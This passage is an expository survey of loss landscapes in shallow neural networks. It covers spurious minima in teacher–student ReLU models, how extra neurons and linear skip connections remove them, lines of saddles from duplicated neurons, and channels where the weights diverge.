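The smallest example has six neurons. Five student neurons nearly match teacher neurons 2 to 6. Each has a component of 0.99 along its own teacher vector, −0.05 along each of the other four, and 0.31 along v₁. The remaining neuron should match v₁ but points away from it, with components of −0.60 along v₁ and 0.22 along each of the other teacher vectors. The loss is about 0.025, compared with 1.02 for a model that always outputs the teacher's average value, so this spurious minimum still accounts for about 98% of the variation in the labels.

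Gradient descent found that minimum in only three of 1,000 runs, but it got stuck much more often in larger networks. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) repeated the count with 10,000 runs per network size in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at a spurious minimum. The columns with 1,000 runs are from Safran and Shamir, and a dash means the study gives no figure.

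| M | K = M, 1,000 runs | K = M, 10,000 runs | K = M + 1, 1,000 runs | K = M + 1, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 33.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 13 | 73.0 | 63.9 | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 10.1 | 18.1 |
| 17 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 20.9 | 36.9 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 94.8 | – | – |

Huang and colleagues describe the two counts as in close agreement, which is fair for K = M, but with one extra neuron their rates are often nearly twice as high or more. In both counts, one extra neuron helps a great deal for small teachers and much less as the teacher grows. With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima, although they tested only students of up to 20 neurons.

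The average loss at the spurious minima also falls relative to the loss of a constant prediction, from 2.5% at M = 6 to about 1% at M = 20. The average loss at M = 20 is 0.033. Larger students are more likely to get stuck, but at points that fit the teacher relatively better.

### The symmetry of the minima

The 36 weights of the six-neuron minimum take only five different values. If the teacher vectors are the coordinate axes, reordering either the coordinates or the student's neurons leaves the loss unchanged. At the global minimum wᵢ = vᵢ, reordering the coordinates and the neurons in the same way also leaves the weights unchanged. The six-neuron minimum keeps this property for the 120 reorderings, out of 720, that leave the first coordinate in place.

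*On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2019) proposes that spurious minima generally keep much of the symmetry of the global minimum. This symmetry reduces the number of unknowns. A minimum with five distinct weight values needs five equations whether the network has 6 neurons or 600, so one can study an infinite family of minima at once. Arjevani and Field's *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) derives the Hessian's eigenvalues for such families.

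### Extra neurons and saddles

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, asked why one or two extra neurons help so much. They proved that extra neurons worsen the shape of the loss around the global minima, so this shape can't explain the benefit. When K = M, the global minima are isolated points, one for each ordering of the neurons, and the loss is strongly convex around each. With any extra neuron, two student neurons can share one teacher neuron in any proportion, so the global minima form continuous sets. Arbitrarily close to nearly every point of these sets, the loss curves downwards in some direction.

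Adding a neuron helps at spurious minima because it can turn them into saddles. Splitting one neuron w of a spurious minimum with K ≤ M into αw and (1 − α)w leaves the network's output unchanged. Safran and colleagues proved that the new point is a saddle for at least one choice of neuron, provided the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most M. The six-neuron minimum meets this condition, since its lengths add up to 5.98. The researchers also ran gradient descent 500 times for each size from 6 to 100. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any of its neurons produced a saddle.

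Arjevani and Field reached a similar conclusion for their symmetric families in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022). Adding two neurons turns all of these minima into saddles without creating new spurious minima, and one neuron is enough for the family with full symmetry.

These theorems concern the minima of the narrower network. A wider network could have other spurious minima that do not come from splitting a neuron, and Safran and colleagues point out that their analysis does not cover those minima.

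### Families of minima

Huang and colleagues found such minima by changing the variables. By the kernel formula, the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Two tables of overlaps contain this information. Q holds the products wᵢ·wⱼ between student neurons, and R holds the products wᵢ·vₘ between student and teacher neurons. (Huang and colleagues divide the products by the number of inputs, which only changes the scale.) For K = M = 17, there are 442 distinct overlaps regardless of the number of inputs, whereas a student with 784 inputs has 13,328 weights.

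The overlaps follow their own differential equations under gradient flow, so one can simulate training without tracking the weights. Plain SGD on fresh examples follows the same equations when the input dimension is large and the learning rate is small enough.

In 10,000 simulated runs with 17 student and 17 teacher neurons, the final losses clustered at a few separate levels. Each level corresponds to a number k₁ of anti-aligned student neurons, which point away from their paired teacher neurons. The six-neuron minimum has k₁ = 1. Because the aligned neurons look alike, as do the anti-aligned ones, Huang and colleagues assumed that Q and R consist of blocks with constant entries, apart from the diagonals. That leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns, and the losses they computed from the solutions match the simulated levels.

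This block pattern is the symmetry that Arjevani and Field described, and it does not depend on exactly perpendicular teacher vectors. With random vectors and 784, 392 or 196 inputs, the loss levels spread out more as the number of inputs fell but stayed centred on the predicted values.

### How an anti-aligned neuron survives

One can write the ReLU as an even half and a linear half:

ρ(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

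A student neuron that points exactly opposite to v₁ computes ½|v₁·x| − ½v₁·x. The even term matches the teacher's, but the linear term has the wrong sign, so the neuron's error is the linear function v₁·x. If all the other neurons matched their teachers exactly, the loss would be 0.5.

The other neurons can supply the missing linear function, because the linear half of the network's output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors. In the six-neuron minimum, each of the five aligned neurons has a component of 0.31 along v₁, so the sum along v₁ is 5 × 0.31 − 0.60 ≈ 0.94, close to the teacher's value of 1. These components add a little error to the even half, but the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.025, and only about 0.0005 of the remaining loss comes from the linear half.

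Huang and colleagues call this a compensation mechanism. The aligned neurons cancel the anti-aligned neuron's effect on the gradient, so gradient descent does not turn it round. If it did turn back while the others kept leaning, the linear half would overshoot. More anti-aligned neurons need more compensation, and beyond some number the arrangement becomes unstable. This may also be why no spurious minima of this kind have been found in small networks, which have few neurons to share the compensation, but no one has proved it.

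Two further experiments fit this account. Anti-aligned neurons appeared again with leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero. They did not appear in a few runs with an S-shaped activation, which has no even part for a reversed neuron to match. Huang and colleagues also forced the student's weight vectors to stay perpendicular and of fixed length, which prevents the compensation. The separate loss levels disappeared, but training at 17 neurons no longer succeeded, so this is weaker evidence.

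### What one or two extra neurons change

Huang and colleagues then trained student networks with 17, 18 and 19 neurons to match a 17-neuron teacher, using 10,000 random starting points for each student size. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with each number of anti-aligned neurons.

| Anti-aligned neurons | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
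| 1 | 27.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0 |
| Not classified | 3.85 | 18.79 | 0.01 |

Adding one neuron removes all minima with a single anti-aligned neuron, as the splitting theorem suggests. Minima with two or more remain. About 22% of the runs with 18 neurons ended at a minimum with two, three or four anti-aligned neurons. The unclassified runs probably include minima with five or six, which Huang and colleagues also found at this width.

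The minima that trap 18-neuron students use the extra neuron and exist only in the wider network. They are not copies of the 17-neuron minima with an idle neuron attached. When Huang and colleagues placed a 17-neuron minimum in a wider network and added a little noise to the weights, the student moved away from it, whereas at K = 17 it returned.

The success rates in the table are uncertain, because the same paper gives other figures for the same settings. In its comparison of training methods, 64.18% of runs reach zero loss with 18 neurons and 77.50% with 19. The text's claim that nearly all runs succeed with one extra neuron matches none of the counts for K = 18. For K = 19 the higher figure seems more plausible, since none of Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs at this size got stuck. When Huang and colleagues also trained the output weights, 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48% of runs succeeded at the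 three widths, so the traps do not depend on fixing the output weights at 1.

Theorems about infinitely wide networks predict that training succeeds, but they do not give the width at which this begins. For a teacher of 17 neurons, two extra neurons in the student seem to be nearly enough. The trend with M suggests that larger teachers need more, and for a different teacher, no width removes every spurious minimum.

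### A trap at every width

*Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives a teacher with three neurons and two inputs for which the loss has a spurious minimum whenever the student has three or more neurons. The student's output weights are trainable. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and point at 0°, 150° and 240°, and its output weights equal 1. The table shows the spurious minimum for a student with three neurons, with each student weight vector scaled to length 1.

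| Teacher neuron | Opposite direction | Nearest student neuron | Student output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 190.1° | 1.39 |
| 150° | 330° | 319.9° | 1.00 |
| 240° | 60° | 65.4° | 0.60 |

All three student neurons point nearly opposite to a teacher neuron. If they were exactly opposite, the error would be linear and given by the sum of the three teacher vectors, which has length only 0.52 because the vectors largely cancel. Small rotations and changes in the output weights remove most of this error. By the kernel formula, the loss at the minimum is about 0.0042, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction.

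The proof that the minimum exists follows Safran and Shamir's method, using exact fractions and a bound on the curvature throughout a box around the candidate point.

Zimmermann and colleagues reproduce the same local minimum in a wider network by replacing the student neuron at 65.4° with several neurons in the same direction whose output weights add up to 0.60. The inputs where that neuron switches on lie on a line through the origin. If two copies turn slightly apart, their combined output rises near this line and, to first order, stays the same elsewhere. The student's output on the line is already too high. For two opposite inputs of length 1 on the line, the student's outputs add up to about 2.11 and the teacher's to 2.00. Turning the copies apart therefore raises the loss, and the point remains a local minimum however many copies there are. The minima that Safran, Yehudai and Shamir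 found in their runs did not have this excess output at any neuron.

Extra neurons still change the shape of the loss around the minimum. With three neurons, the minimum is strict up to rescaling, so it is a spurious valley. With four or more, it is flat, and a path leads out of it along which the loss never rises, though gradient descent does not follow that path. The path first moves all the output weight of the copies onto one of them. A copy left with zero output weight can then turn to 240°, the direction of the third teacher neuron, without changing the network's output. Raising its output weight from there lowers the loss.

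Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, for networks with two inputs, the student's neurons point in at most 2M different directions at any critical point where all its output weights are positive, where M is the number of teacher neurons. A student of 1,000 neurons trained on the three-neuron teacher can therefore have at most six distinct directions at such a point, and all its other neurons are duplicates.

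### Adding a linear skip

Student neurons must lean only because a reversed neuron has the wrong linear half. This suggests adding a trainable linear term b·x directly from input to output, which could correct the error by itself. In the three-neuron example, a student with neurons at exactly 180°, 330° and 60°, output weights of 1 and b = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ fits the teacher perfectly.

Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, this linear skip guarantees zero loss at every local minimum where the student's output weights are all non-negative. The teacher's output weights must be positive, its weight vectors must lie in one plane, and the student must have at least as many neurons as the teacher. The theorem holds for any number of inputs, whether or not the teacher has a linear term of its own.

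The proof begins with the split of the ReLU into ½|z| and ½z. Gaussian inputs are symmetric around zero, so even and linear functions are uncorrelated, and the loss separates into two parts:

L = (loss of the even halves) + ½‖b − b*‖².

Here b* is the skip that makes the linear parts of student and teacher agree, given the student's other weights. At any local minimum b = b*, which leaves only the even halves to fit. The rest of the argument shows that this remaining problem has no spurious minima:

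1. If a student neuron has an output weight of zero at a local minimum, the fit must already be perfect, because otherwise the neuron could turn to a useful direction and lower the loss.
2. Every student neuron with a positive output weight lies in the teacher's plane.
3. The function ½|w·x| is the same for w and −w, so each neuron acts as a line through the origin and not as an arrow. At a spurious minimum, the student's lines and the teacher's lines would have to alternate around the circle. This is possible only if there are equally many of each, so it rules out spurious minima for K > M.
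4. When K = M and the lines do alternate, there is still an explicit direction in which the loss curves downwards.

The spurious minimum in the table fails at step 3. Treated as lines, the teacher's neurons are at 0°, 60° and 150°, and the student's are at 10.1°, 65.4° and 139.9°. No teacher line lies between the student lines at 65.4° and 139.9°, so the point cannot be a spurious minimum once the network has a skip connection.

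Zimmermann and colleagues formalised all their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI systems did much of the proof search, including the search that produced the inequality behind step 4. The team could not turn the proof of that inequality into one that people could reasonably follow, so the full derivation exists only in Lean.

### How far the results reach

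The skip theorem does not yet cover the minima of Safran and Shamir, since six perpendicular teacher vectors cannot all lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary. Steps 1 and 2 hold in any number of dimensions, but the argument about alternating lines has no obvious counterpart in more than two dimensions.

The theorem also requires positive output weights in both the student and the teacher. Gradient descent can make some of the student's output weights negative, and the theorem does not cover minima where this has happened. It excludes teachers such as |x₁| − |x₂|, which need negative output weights.

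The exact formulas require Gaussian inputs because the kernel depends on a distribution that looks the same in every direction, and the separation of the loss depends on one that is symmetric around zero. Real images have neither property. Zimmermann and colleagues have a partial result for finite data that approximate a Gaussian closely enough. It rules out only spurious minima that are the lowest point within a fixed distance, and the required accuracy of the approximation depends on that distance. Spurious minima that are lowest only within a shorter distance may remain in the training loss.

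The skip in the theorem also differs from the shortcuts in a ResNet, which go around blocks of layers inside a deep network. Plots of such networks look smoother with shortcuts, but the theorem does not explain why, because its proof depends on the kernel for a single hidden layer and no comparable formula exists for deeper networks.

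## Duplicated neurons and channels to infinity

Splitting a neuron into copies leaves a network's output unchanged, and in the teacher–student model it often turned a spurious minimum into a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, analysed this splitting in one-hidden-layer networks with smooth activation functions, one output and trainable output weights. Depending on the data, the resulting networks can lie on a flat stretch of local minima or on a line of saddles. In later experiments, many training runs ended up beside such lines, in channels where the loss keeps falling very slowly while the weights grow without limit.

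### From a critical point to a line

A neuron with input weights w and output weight u can be replaced by two copies that keep the input weights w and have output weights γu and (1 − γ)u. The copies' contributions add up to the original neuron's for any number γ. If u is 2, the copies could have output weights 1 and 1, or 3 and −1.

If the small network is at a critical point, so is the larger one, whatever the value of γ. To see why, let eᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on example i. For the original neuron, the gradient is zero when

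∂L/∂u = Σ eᵢρ(w·xᵢ) = 0 and ∂L/∂w = u · Σ eᵢρ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ = 0.

The larger network has the same outputs, so every eᵢ is unchanged. The derivative with respect to each copy's output weight is still Σ eᵢρ(w·xᵢ), which is zero. The gradient with respect to a copy's input weights is the old gradient multiplied by γ or by 1 − γ, so it is also zero. As γ varies, the weights trace a straight line of critical points, all with the same loss.

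### Stable and unstable stretches

Whether a point on the line is a minimum depends on what happens when the copies move apart. Shift their input weights to w + (1 − γ)δ and w − γδ, for a small vector δ. The average of the two, weighted by their output weights, is still w, so the output does not change to first order. To second order the loss changes by

½γ(1 − γ) · δᵀBδ, where B = u · Σ eᵢρ″(w·xᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ.

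Fukumizu and Amari proved that the signs of B's eigenvalues settle the matter, provided the small network is at a minimum where its Hessian has only positive eigenvalues:

- If all eigenvalues of B are positive, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles.
- If all are negative, the points with γ below 0 or above 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles.
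- If B has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle.

A stable stretch always ends at a saddle. A path can follow the stretch to that saddle at constant loss and then descend, so the stretch is not the floor of a valley.

With one input and no bias, B is a single number, so the line has a stable stretch unless B is zero. Fukumizu and Amari tested such a case with sigmoid neurons and 100 data points. The best single neuron had an input weight of 0.475 and an output weight of 0.984, which gave B = 1.91. They split it into two equal copies and computed the loss at a million nearby points, all of which had a higher loss than the split point.

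They also started a network with three tanh neurons near one of these minima and trained it on one example at a time. The loss barely changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped steeply. They attribute the drop to noise from the single-example updates pushing the weights back and forth along the stable stretch until they happen to reach its end. However, Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) analysed SGD near these lines and found regions that attract the weights because of the noise, which makes learning much slower than with exact gradients.

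Ding, Li and Sun (2026) extended the classification to any number of copies in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*. If B has only positive eigenvalues, the split point is a local minimum exactly when every copy has a positive share of the output weight, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If B has only negative eigenvalues, exactly one share must be positive and the others negative, such as 1.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Splitting a neuron at a saddle gives only saddles. So widening a network usually adds ways out of a bad minimum.

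### How many lines there are

Because of permutation symmetry, a single critical point of a small network appears many times in a larger one. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, counted the copies. A critical point with three neurons gives 36 lines in a network with four, because there are three neurons to duplicate and 12 ways to arrange the result. For a network widened from r to m neurons, the number of such sets is

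G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r − i) · C(r, i) · i^m, with i running from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r. This is the number of ways to give m neurons r roles so that every role is filled.

A global minimum with zero loss appears in more places, because the extra neuron can also have zero output weight and any input weights. This adds 24 sets to the 36. When the loss is above zero, points where the extra neuron has zero output weight are generally not critical points, because changing that weight would usually reduce the error.

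Şimşek and colleagues compared the two counts as the width grows. Suppose that fitting the data exactly takes at least 30 neurons. In a network with 31, each critical point of a 29-neuron network appears in about 6.6 times as many sets as the global minimum does. With 300 neurons, the sets of global minima outnumber critical sets of this kind by more than 25,000 to 1, assuming that the smaller networks have few distinct critical points (only one at 29 neurons).

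These counts are a weak guide to training because each set is thin, most contain saddles, and the formula doesn't measure how many starting points lead to each set. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks with 5 and with 45 neurons to match a teacher with 4, from 50 random starts. The 45-neuron networks always reached zero loss, but only a fraction of the 5-neuron networks did. If each smaller network has one critical point, the formulas give the 5-neuron network only 181 critical sets and 360 sets of global minima, so the counts don't explain its failures.

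### How often training stops on a line

Martinelli and colleagues call these stable stretches plateau saddles. When the neurons had no biases, 10% to 30% of their runs ended in these flat minima. They followed gradient flow on 10,000 data points with a numerical solver, using 100 random starts for the smallest network and 1,600 for the largest. Networks of different widths often reached exactly the same loss on plateau saddles because they computed the same function.

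Their near-disappearance in networks with biases is harder to explain. A bias adds a row and a column to B, so one more eigenvalue must have the same sign as the others, but this alone hardly explains such a sharp drop. In networks with several outputs or layers, a second matrix must also be exactly zero. Martinelli and colleagues cite an argument by Petzka and Sminchisescu that an exactly zero matrix is extremely unlikely in practice.

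So the lines themselves seem to be a minor obstacle in ordinary networks. The trouble is in the terrain next to them.

### Channels where the weights diverge

Martinelli and colleagues found that training runs starting near a line of saddles often enter a channel in which two neurons' input weights converge to the same vector while their output weights diverge to plus and minus infinity. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but more and more slowly.

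To see how common this is from ordinary random starts, they trained 4,420 networks with biases, most of them with one hidden layer of 2 to 16 neurons and with 2 to 16 inputs. The targets were a polynomial-based function and four families of random functions of increasing roughness. They counted a run as a channel if it passed three tests:

- the norm of all the weights exceeded 1,000;
- two neurons' input weights had a cosine distance below 0.001, so they pointed in almost the same direction;
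- more than 90% of the size of the parameter updates lay in the directions that the channel uses.

On each of the five kinds of target, a substantial share of runs entered channels, and the share was larger for rougher targets. Final losses in channels covered about the same range as those at ordinary minima. Networks with two or three hidden layers had channels in every layer, sometimes in several layers at once.

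*SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under gradient flow with common smooth activation functions, either the weights settle at a critical point or they grow without limit while the loss levels off. The theorem does not give the probability of each outcome, which the 4,420 runs estimate for small networks.

### How two neurons become a gated linear unit

The diverging weights serve a purpose, which a change of variables makes clear. Write the pair's weights as

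w₁ = w + εd, w₂ = w − εd, u₁ = c/2 + s/(2ε), u₂ = c/2 − s/(2ε),

where d is a direction of length 1, and c and s are fixed numbers. As ε shrinks, the input weights converge and the output weights diverge with opposite signs. The pair's combined output is

(c/2)[ρ(w₁·x) + ρ(w₂·x)] + s · [ρ(w₁·x) − ρ(w₂·x)]/(2ε).

The second bracket is the difference between two nearby values of ρ, and dividing it by 2ε gives a finite-difference estimate of a derivative. In the limit the pair computes

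c · ρ(w·x) + s(d·x) · ρ′(w·x).

The last term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function s(d·x) by a gate ρ′(w·x) that opens or closes depending on the input. For softplus, the gate is the sigmoid. The approximation is already good at moderate weights. With softplus, one input x = 1, w = d = s = 1, c = 0 and ε = 0.1, the output weights are 5 and −5, and the pair outputs 0.7309, compared with 0.7311 in the limit.

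The errors to the left and right of w cancel to first order, so the loss differs from its limit by an amount proportional to ε². Since the gap D between the output weights is s/ε, this difference shrinks like 1/D² and the slope along the channel like 1/D³. Widening the gap tenfold makes the slope a thousand times smaller, which is why the floor of a channel looks flat.

The channel's walls also get steeper. If the output weights are 500 and −500, changing one neuron's input weight by 0.001 can change the network's output by as much as 0.5. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grows like 1/ε². In the networks Martinelli and colleagues trained, the largest Hessian eigenvalues were higher in channels than at ordinary minima and kept rising during training, while the smallest were tiny, so channels are sharper than ordinary minima in one direction and flatter in another.

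It is harder to establish whether the loss keeps falling all the way to infinity. The solver never stopped in a channel, but it also never got 1/ε beyond a few hundred, so Martinelli and colleagues repeatedly halved ε by hand and let gradient flow settle again. For a network with eight inputs and eight neurons, the loss fell at every stage, and w, d, c and s converged.

A network with two neurons and four weights is small enough to analyse almost completely. In this example, the target function has a wiggle that one S-shaped neuron cannot fit, but that such a neuron plus its own derivative fits well. The loss has two channels, and the best possible fit lies at infinity along one of them, so no finite weights reach it.

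### A plane with two channels, one of them real

Martinelli and colleagues also plotted the loss around one line of saddles, which is a good test of how far to trust a slice. They trained a network with four inputs and three neurons to a minimum, then duplicated a neuron to get a line of critical points of the four-neuron network. One axis of the plot is γ, and the other is the Hessian direction of most negative curvature, recomputed at each γ. Choosing the axes this way is more careful than using a random plane, which would probably have missed the descent directions.

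The surface shows a ridge along the line with a long groove on each side, so there seem to be two channels to infinity. The grooves were still there when the plot was extended to very large γ. Gradient flow was started at γ = 1.5, a tiny step off the line on each side. On one side, the weights entered a channel, where γ kept growing, the loss fell very slowly and the updates became parallel to the line. On the other side, the weights went to an ordinary minimum at a finite distance.

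The false channel looks real because the plot holds all the other weights fixed. The loss falls in directions outside the plotted plane, so gradient flow leaves the channel. The real channel runs parallel to the line of saddles but away from where it appears in the plot, because the weights moved a long way in other directions before settling into it. The plot correctly shows that the loss falls on both sides of the line, since any descent within a slice is also a descent in the full space. However, it cannot show whether the loss rises away from a groove in the directions it omits.

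### Calling a trained network "at a flat minimum"

Ordinary training never gets far along a channel. On a bowl with curvature λ, a gradient step of size h multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − hλ, so each step lands farther from the bottom once λ exceeds 2/h. A channel's curvature rises as the weights move along it, until it reaches this limit. In the four-weight example, both SGD and Adam found the channels easily and then stayed near the entrance for about 50,000 epochs. Since curvature grows like 1/ε², making the step size 100 times smaller lets ε shrink only tenfold. Weight decay also stops progress, because the penalty on larger weights eventually outweighs the tiny reduction in loss.

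A run in this state is not at a minimum of the loss, although its constant loss, finite weights and directions with almost no curvature are the usual signs of a flat minimum. Its sharpness reflects the step size as much as the solution, so two networks in the same channel, trained with different step sizes, would stop at different sharpness while computing nearly the same function. Low curvature here is poor evidence that flat solutions generalise better.

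The weights are a better check than the loss. One can search each layer for pairs of neurons with nearly equal input weights and large output weights of opposite sign. Duplicated neurons whose output weights do not diverge in this way suggest a plateau saddle instead. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models too, including in the fully connected layers of transformers, but their experiments use at most 16 neurons per layer.

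### ReLU networks

The classification by B needs a smooth activation function. A ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, so on a finite data set B is zero whenever no training input lies exactly on the neuron's kink. In that case, after a small change, both copies of the neuron are still active on the same examples as the original, and their combined output on the training set is one the original neuron could also produce. Duplicating a neuron at a local minimum therefore gives another local minimum for every γ.

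Inputs that lie on a kink complicate this, and training tends to move kinks onto inputs. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, handle such inputs by computing slopes separately in each direction. They prove that in networks with one output, a stationary point is a local minimum exactly when it has no "escape neuron". Such a neuron has zero output weight and can turn in a direction where it would help reduce the error. They also trained a network of 50 ReLU neurons on five data points, starting with very small weights. The neurons gathered in a few directions, and training left two saddles, at about 42,000 and 152,000 epochs, before it stopped at a local minimum. One group of neurons ended with its kink exactly on a training input.

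Martinelli and colleagues note that gradient flow in ReLU networks gets stuck at such kinks before it can follow a channel. With unlimited data, the kinks smooth out and channels can exist. Their example is a target equal to x₂ where x₁ is positive and zero elsewhere. The pair of neurons [ρ(x₁ + εx₂) − ρ(x₁)]/ε approaches this target as ε shrinks to zero. No finite weights fit it exactly, because the target jumps at x₁ = 0 and a ReLU network with finite weights is continuous.

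For the population loss, the error along the line where a neuron switches on takes the place of B. In the teacher–student trap that survives at every width, the student's output on that line is too high, so rotating copies of a neuron away from each other raises the loss. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) gives a case where this error is zero. Two ReLU neurons with output weights 1 and −1 learn a linear function a·x. If their input weights are α₁a and α₂a, with α₁ and α₂ positive, the network computes (α₁ − α₂)ρ(a·x). When α₁ − α₂ = 1, the network is correct for positive a·x and outputs zero for negative a·x. At all such points the gradient is zero although the loss is positive, and no direction has negative curvature. Gradient descent can therefore drift along these saddles for a long time.

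*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), a more recent study by some of the same researchers, sorts failed ReLU runs differently. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues trained students with biases on large but finite data sets. In the failed runs, either a neuron's kink had moved outside the data, which leaves the neuron dead or purely linear, or the student had reached a minimum with every kink inside the data. They do not list channels among the outcomes.

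Duplication still appears in one of their simplified models, which has two teacher neurons, two student neurons, no biases and output weights that are always at their best values. This model has spurious minima where both students align with the same teacher neuron, leaving the other unmatched, but only if the teacher's output weights have opposite signs. In the larger networks, learning the output weights faster and the biases more slowly made more students succeed, mainly because fewer neurons left the range of the data.

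## Where gradient descent ends up on one-hidden-layer networks

A theorem that rules out spurious valleys guarantees that from every starting point there is a path along which the loss never rises. The proof can use any such path, including one with flat stretches, but gradient flow always moves in the direction of steepest descent. Along gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², and the weights stop moving where the gradient is zero, so it cannot travel along a flat stretch.

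The paths in the proofs rely on flat stretches, where a neuron with zero output weight turns towards a useful direction. Gradient flow never turns such a neuron, because the gradient for a neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weight. This is why the two neurons discussed earlier, which both respond to the same data point, stayed stuck even though a path out existed. The barrier bounds in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* also concern freely chosen paths and do not imply that training converges.

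Predicting where training ends requires following the trajectory of the weights. The endpoint depends on the number of neurons and on the size and direction of their initial weights.

### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Take a ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weights u. Rescaling them to cw and u/c leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative of the loss with respect to c is zero at c = 1:

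w·∇_wL − u·∇_uL = 0.

Gradient flow changes w at the rate −∇_wL and u at the rate −∇_uL, which gives

d/dt (‖w‖² − ‖u‖²) = −2(w·∇_wL − u·∇_uL) = 0.

Each neuron's difference q = ‖w‖² − ‖u‖² therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. If the network has one output and q is negative, then u² = ‖w‖² − q is at least −q, so u cannot reach zero or change sign. With several outputs, u is a vector and can turn to the opposite direction without passing through zero. The obstruction disappears if there are also several inputs.

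Nurisso and colleagues count the resulting separate regions. With k neurons of negative q, the output weights have 2ᵏ possible sign patterns, and gradient flow cannot move between them. The order of the neurons does not matter, so regions with the same number of positive signs are equivalent, which leaves k + 1 cases. For example, ten such neurons give 1,024 regions but 11 distinct cases.

One experiment tested the obstruction on a network with two ReLU neurons and no biases, using the target −(x₁ + x₂) and 8,000 inputs from the unit square. The target is negative, so a good fit needs a negative output weight. In one run, both output weights started positive with q = −0.1 and stayed positive. The fit was poor, since a network with positive output weights can do no better than output zero, which leaves a mean squared error of about 1.17. In another run, the second neuron started with q = 0.1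 instead, its output weight changed sign, and the network learned the target.

These runs used gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, which kept q within one per cent of its starting value. A step of size h changes q by h²(‖∇_wL‖² − ‖∇_uL‖²), so q is approximately conserved when steps are small. The same formula holds for each step of SGD, because the loss on a batch has the same scaling symmetry. Adam does not conserve q, because it also uses gradients from earlier steps. Weight decay does not conserve q either, but under gradient flow it shrinks q towards zero without changing its sign, so a trapped output weight remains trapped.

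The obstruction also mattered on a real data set. Nurisso and colleagues trained networks with two to nine hidden neurons to classify breast cancer cases, using 100 random starts for each combination of width and number of neurons with positive q. The average test loss fell as the number of neurons with positive q rose, and this number mattered more than their share of the hidden neurons. With common initialisation schemes, neurons with negative q become very unlikely when the network has many inputs and hidden neurons, so the obstruction mostly affects small networks or unusual starts.

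### Infinitely many neurons

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that gradient flow can reach a global minimum when the hidden layer is infinitely wide. They treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its input and output weights. A network of m neurons is then a cloud of m points, which determines the network's output if that output is the average of the neurons' contributions. As m grows, the cloud approaches a continuous distribution, in what is called the mean-field limit.

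The network's output is linear in the distribution, so mixing two distributions equally averages their outputs, and a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. The order of the neurons no longer matters. The two orderings of the neurons that compute |x| are the same distribution, even though averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero.

Convexity alone does not complete the proof. Gradient flow moves each neuron continuously, so it cannot mix distributions, which would require removing neurons from one place and putting them in another. It can therefore stop at a distribution where every neuron has zero gradient but the loss is not minimal.

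At such a point, adding a small neuron in some unoccupied direction would lower the loss. A tiny neuron already pointing that way would grow, because a larger input weight speeds up the growth of the output weight and vice versa. The proof therefore requires that the starting neurons cover all directions, with both signs of output weight, and that the flow preserve this coverage. The flow does so when the neurons' contributions depend smoothly on their weights. Under these conditions, if gradient flow converges, it converges to a global minimum.

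The theorem assumes convergence and a regularity condition that is hard to check. ReLU also needs a different parameterisation, because its kink makes the ordinary one non-differentiable. Input weights move during training, so the hidden neurons adapt to the task, which is called feature learning. But the theorem doesn't give a convergence rate or a sufficient finite width.

According to Chizat and Bach, three other groups independently studied the same limit for squared error: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos. The three groups' main results describe how closely SGD, with or without added noise, follows the limiting flow. Mei and co-workers also proved a quantitative result showing that SGD with added noise reaches an approximate minimum.

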